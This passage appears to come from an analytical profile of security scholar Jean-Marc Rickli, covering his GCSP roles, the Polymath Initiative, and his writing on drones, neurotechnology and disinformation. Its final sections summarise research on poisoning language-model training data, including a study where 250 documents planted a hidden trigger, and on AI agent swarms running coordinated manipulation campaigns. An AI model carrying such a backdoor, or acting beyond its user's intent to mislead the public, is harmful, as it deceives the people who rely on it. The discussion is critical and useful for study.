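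The concept is less useful for explaining what happens next. A militia has its own interests, so it can bargain, change sides or keep fighting after its patron wants peace. An ordinary drone has no interests. It can malfunction, or an enemy can jam or hack it, but its owner can't solve these problems as a patron might with a militia, by offering more money or threatening to cut off supplies. The term "proxy war" keeps attention on the political relationship between patron and fighter, which often decides how such wars end.

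It is also unclear which weapons count as surrogates. If a drone counts because it spares soldiers from danger, then a cruise missile or long-range artillery might count too. Krieg and Rickli can reply that autonomy makes the difference, since a machine that chooses its own targets takes over part of the soldier's job. That reply works well for future weapons, but less well for the remotely piloted drones in their examples, because a human crew still makes the decisions.

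More capable AI may narrow the gap between the two kinds of surrogate. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) examines AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. It discusses risks specific to these agents, as well as strategic stability and proliferation, two of Rickli's themes from 2015. Because such an agent finds its own way to a goal, it can do things its user never intended, which is more like a militia acting against its patron's wishes than a missile malfunctioning.

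## Work and advisory roles at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy

The GCSP grew out of a nine-month course in international security that the Swiss government ran for Swiss and foreign officials. The government turned the course into a foundation in 1995, and a year later the centre became Switzerland's practical contribution to NATO's Partnership for Peace. Its council now has 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva, according to the GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The member states include the United States, China, Ukraine and Belarus.

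Switzerland still pays for most of the centre's work. Parliament sets a budget for the GCSP and two sister centres every four years, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA, *The Geneva Centres*, 2026). The ministry has asked the GCSP to find more money elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024, the centre's budget rose from 13.5 to 16.4 million Swiss francs, and the share from other sources rose from 18.7 to 26.2 percent, according to an evaluation the ministry commissioned (Bolger, Chounet-Cambas and Watkins, *External Evaluation of the Geneva Centres, Switzerland 2024-2027*, 2026). Recent donors include the United States, China, the European Union and Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry (GCSP, *Building Peace Together*, 2026).

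The students are mostly mid-career and senior diplomats, military officers, civil servants and aid workers. The centre also trains Swiss officers who are about to become lieutenant colonels or colonels, and future defence attachés, who represent their armed forces at embassies abroad. It estimates that it has trained a tenth of the world's defence attachés. Its annual report gives 1,960 participants in 2025, but Bolger and colleagues give 986. The higher number may include workshops that the evaluators didn't count as courses.

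Bolger and colleagues rated the teaching highly but found the centre's specialism less clear than those of its sister centres. They considered its publications good but found that they covered too many subjects without an obvious strategy. They thought technology, Rickli's field, could set the centre apart.

### From risk and resilience to emerging risks

The GCSP published a brief by Rickli in 2007, almost ten years before the first record of him as one of its experts. He may not have worked there at the time, since policy institutes often publish work by outsiders.

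His earliest known title on the centre's staff was head, or cluster leader, of Global Risk and Resilience. ImmuniWeb's *Jean-Marc Rickli*, an undated biography, places this cluster within a larger programme on emerging security challenges. The cluster had its present name by the centre's annual report for 2021, an extract from which appears as GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risk*. The name probably changed at about that time. The introduction to GCSP's *Perspective on Global and Emerging Risk*, an interview about risks in 2021, gives Rickli his new title, but his colleague still calls him the "global risk and resilience specialist". The new title seems to be a new name for the same job rather than a promotion.

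The cluster bases its work on a distinction between threats and risks. A threat comes from someone who has both the means and the intention to do harm. During the Cold War, each side knew roughly what the other had and wanted. A risk is the chance that something bad, such as a pandemic, will happen, even if nobody intends it. Its size depends on how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. GCSP's *Global and Emerging Risks* uses this distinction to argue that security policy should move from defence to resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a shock and recover.

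The argument applies better to pandemics and accidents than to Russia, whose intentions and capabilities have been fairly plain since 2022. European governments have responded by buying weapons, and Swiss interviewees told Bolger and colleagues that Western armed forces had lost interest in some of the centre's subjects. The definition also makes it hard to decide what to leave out. Rickli's cluster covers conflicts between states, political risks to companies, and technologies from AI to synthetic biology. A separate GCSP cluster under Nayef Al-Rodhan also works on AI, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces, which may be one reason outsiders find the centre's specialism unclear.

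Rickli teaches on the centre's courses and gives talks elsewhere. His cluster offered two online courses in 2026, one in May on how new technologies combine and one in November on geopolitical risk. In 2025 it gave more than 50 presentations, including at a conference on nuclear deterrence in Pakistan and an AI summit in Doha. It also gave more than 50 media interviews that year, compared with more than 90 in 2024. Bolger and colleagues treat the 2024 figure as a sign of visibility, but they criticise the GCSP for measuring its activity more than its results.

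He also edits Strategic Security Analyses, a series of papers that each examine one security issue through concrete examples. Its subjects in 2025 included drone warfare, critical minerals, legal rights for nature and Guatemala's change of government. This range is useful to a general reader but also illustrates the evaluators' complaint.

### The Polymath Initiative

Rickli founded and directs the Polymath Initiative, a fellowship programme for scientists whose work could affect international security. He had already made the case for it in an interview from about 2019, headlined with a call for a return of polymaths, people learned in several fields.

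The programme addresses what the GCSP calls "silo thinking". Scientists may develop a technology without considering how someone could misuse it, and officials may write rules without understanding the technology. The programme tries to train people who can explain each side to the other. Fellows serve for two years and keep their university jobs. In the first year they take part in the centre's courses and workshops, and in the second they can write for its publications.

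GCSP's *The Polymath Initiative* dates the programme's launch to May 2021, whereas GCSP's *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2021) dates it to 7 December. The programme may have started in May and launched publicly in December. The first three fellows were Kevin Esvelt (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, synthetic biology), Sandra Scott-Hayward (Queen's University Belfast, AI) and Ricardo Chavarriaga (Zurich University of Applied Sciences, neurotechnology). Three more joined in 2023.

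The programme now has four fellowships, with cybersecurity added as a field. GCSP's *Experts* lists Fred Heiding, a computer security researcher at Harvard, as the cybersecurity fellow. The Didier and Martine Primat Foundation has supported the programme from the start and pays for two of the fellowships from 2025 to 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, pays for the other two.

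Esvelt, one of the fellows, wrote a GCSP paper in 2022 on preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Kate Adamala, the second synthetic biology fellow, was among the scientists who warned in *Science* in December 2024 about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms.

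It is hard to know how much of this the fellowship caused. Esvelt was already well known for warning about the misuse of biotechnology, and the article on mirror life had many authors with no connection to Geneva. The initiative's own contribution is easier to see in the panels it has organised at the international summits on responsible military AI. These panels covered swarms in 2023, the combination of AI with other technologies in 2024 and AI agents in 2026.

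### Outside roles

Rickli represents the GCSP in the governmental talks on autonomous weapons at the UN, according to his GCSP staff page. Some older biographies, including one from PubAffairs Bruxelles, call him an expert on these weapons "for the United Nations", which could wrongly suggest a UN appointment, since the GCSP is not part of the UN.

He also co-chairs the Emerging Security Challenges Working Group of the Partnership for Peace Consortium (PfPC), a network of defence academies and research institutes. The PfPC lists him as a chairperson with Lieutenant Colonel Falk Tettweiler of the George C. Marshall Center in Germany, but the listing still has Rickli's old GCSP title and may be out of date. Other evidence suggests that he remained active. The group met at the GCSP in August 2024 to discuss synthetic biology and generative AI, and in June 2025 to discuss technology and leadership.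 In January 2025 he and Gëzim Vllasi published an article in the consortium's journal on the weaponisation of emerging technologies, written from the group's perspective. An earlier conference in Sofia, reported in PfPC's *Emerging Security Challenges Working Group Holds Annual Conference in Sofia*, covered neurotechnology and AI.

Rickli co-curates an online map of international security issues for the World Economic Forum, as its profile *Jean-Marc Rickli* confirms. He has also taken part in expert workshops for the Forum's annual Global Risks Report, and his GCSP interviewer said he had reviewed the report for many years. In the interview, Rickli described the report as a record of what decision-makers worried about in the previous year, rather than a forecast. The 2021 edition, for example, ranked infectious disease first by impact, just after the first year of COVID-19.

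GCSP reports that in 2025 Rickli's cluster continued to advise the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces through a board on digitalisation. His speaker profile for IDSF, an Austrian security forum, lists him as a member of that board.

The evidence for his other posts comes from mostly undated biographies. They share so much wording that three of them are hardly better evidence than one. *Jean-Marc Rickli*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, is typical.

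| Post | Where it appears | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee, University of Geneva | GCSP staff page, World Economic Forum, IDSF | Listed as current |
| Research ethics committee, European Research Council | World Economic Forum, IDSF | Listed as current |
| Advisory board, Tech4Trust, a Swiss programme for cybersecurity start-ups | GCSP staff page, World Economic Forum, IDSF, GESDA | Listed as current |
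| Senior adviser on AI, The Future Society, an AI policy organisation | GCSP staff page, World Economic Forum, GESDA | Uncertain: missing from the IDSF profile |
| Non-resident fellow, TRENDS Research and Advisory, Abu Dhabi | GCSP staff page, PubAffairs Bruxelles | Uncertain: missing from the IDSF profile |
| Adviser, Gulf State Analytics, Washington | GCSP staff page | Uncertain: missing from the IDSF profile |
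| Member, IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems | GESDA, PubAffairs Bruxelles | Probably past |
| Research fellow, King's College London | PubAffairs Bruxelles | Probably past |

According to his World Economic Forum author page, Rickli also consults for governments and for companies in industries such as banking, energy and defence. The page doesn't list any clients. This work and the fellowship in Abu Dhabi are relevant when reading his research, since he writes about military technology and the Gulf.

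According to his biographies, *Le Temps* named him one of the 100 most influential French-speaking Swiss in 2020. A later distinction is better documented: in October 2025, the French magazine *L'Express* chose him as one of 29 "visionaries" for a special issue on the future. Its article was about the merging of digital and biological technology, including the possibility of an AI getting hold of a new pathogen.

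### Writing on AI and the brain

The Forum's Global Risks Report for 2017 included a short piece by Rickli on AI and the future of warfare. He repeated his warning that swarms would favour attackers, and added an argument based on AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016 with moves that puzzled experts. AlphaGo was designed to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. Rickli feared that a weapon designed this way would treat a victory that killed one adversary as no different from one that killed a thousand, and would therefore violate the principle of proportionality.

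The comparison makes it easy to understand a real danger, that a machine may pursue exactly the goal it was given and ignore everything its designers left out. But it is weaker as an argument about the law. Proportionality forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain, and it does not limit the number of enemy soldiers an army may kill. Designers could also include civilian deaths in the weapon's goal, but the machine would then have to estimate those deaths and the value of the target during a battle, which is a harder problem.

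By 2021 Rickli was also writing about neurotechnology. He and Marcello Ienca, an ethicist in the field, contributed a chapter on its security and military implications, and those of AI, to a Springer book on clinical uses of the two technologies. Medicine is a natural starting point because the same device can have medical and military uses. An implant that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor could, in principle, let a soldier control a drone.

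In his GCSP interview, Rickli said that some brain-computer interfaces could already read thoughts and influence the brain. He added that future devices might change how people think so directly that weapons would matter less in war. He wanted governments to consider such misuse before the technology matured.

Planning early is sensible, but he describes capabilities well beyond those of current devices. The most capable ones mainly decode intended movements or speech, and they require surgery and a cooperative patient. Electrical stimulation can reduce a tremor or alter a mood, but that is very different from giving someone a chosen belief. Lying is a much easier way for an enemy to change what people believe.

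### Disinformation aimed at people and machines

Rickli has written about information and cognitive warfare since at least 2016, when he and Anja Kaspersen published an article for the World Economic Forum on social media and the "war of narratives". He wrote a GCSP brief on cognitive warfare in 2023 and an article on "weapons of mass disinformation" for *Geneva Policy Outlook* in January 2025. He then began working with Tobias Knappe, who coordinates the Polymath Initiative, and in October 2025 they published a GCSP paper on how societies can resist cognitive warfare.

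In *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, a 2026 article for the Forum, Rickli and Knappe extend the argument from people to AI systems. They distinguish disinformation, which manipulates a particular story, from cognitive warfare, which tries to change how people make sense of events and reach decisions. They expect AI agents to make both easier. Earlier bots followed fixed rules, but a group of agents could receive a goal, divide up the work and adapt to the public's response with little supervision. It could also make a fringe opinion look popular by posting as thousands of separate people.

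The argument also extends to language models, which learn from text on the open web. An attacker can publish false material there and hope that it enters their training data. Where little reliable information exists, such as in the first hours of a crisis, a swarm can publish false claims before journalists report the facts, and a chatbot may then repeat them. Models can also degrade without any attacker if they train on too much text from other models and reinforce one another's mistakes. In each case the errors may reach people who rely on the models, so an attacker might mislead many people without contacting them.

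To show that the danger is "not hypothetical", Rickli and Knappe cite a University of Southern California study in which 500 agents coordinated by themselves to promote a political candidate on a simulated social network. The study shows that agents can organise a campaign, but not that the campaign would change real votes.

They also cite a finding that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a language model. In that experiment, which Anthropic and British researchers published in 2025, a trigger phrase made the models produce gibberish. Making a model present a false account of a war as true is a different task, because its training data will usually also include many true accounts. The danger is greater on obscure subjects, where there are fewer true accounts to counter the false ones.

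Rickli and Knappe recommend teaching people media and AI literacy, checking information before acting on it, and changing the incentives that lead platforms to reward attention over accuracy. They also suggest technical measures, including better tools for seeing how models work, defensive agents that look for suspicious coordination, and "sovereign" or in-house models trained on verified data. Such models could protect a ministry or a bank from poisoned text, but they also give whoever verifies the data considerable power over the output. An authoritarian government could use the same method to exclude inconvenient facts.
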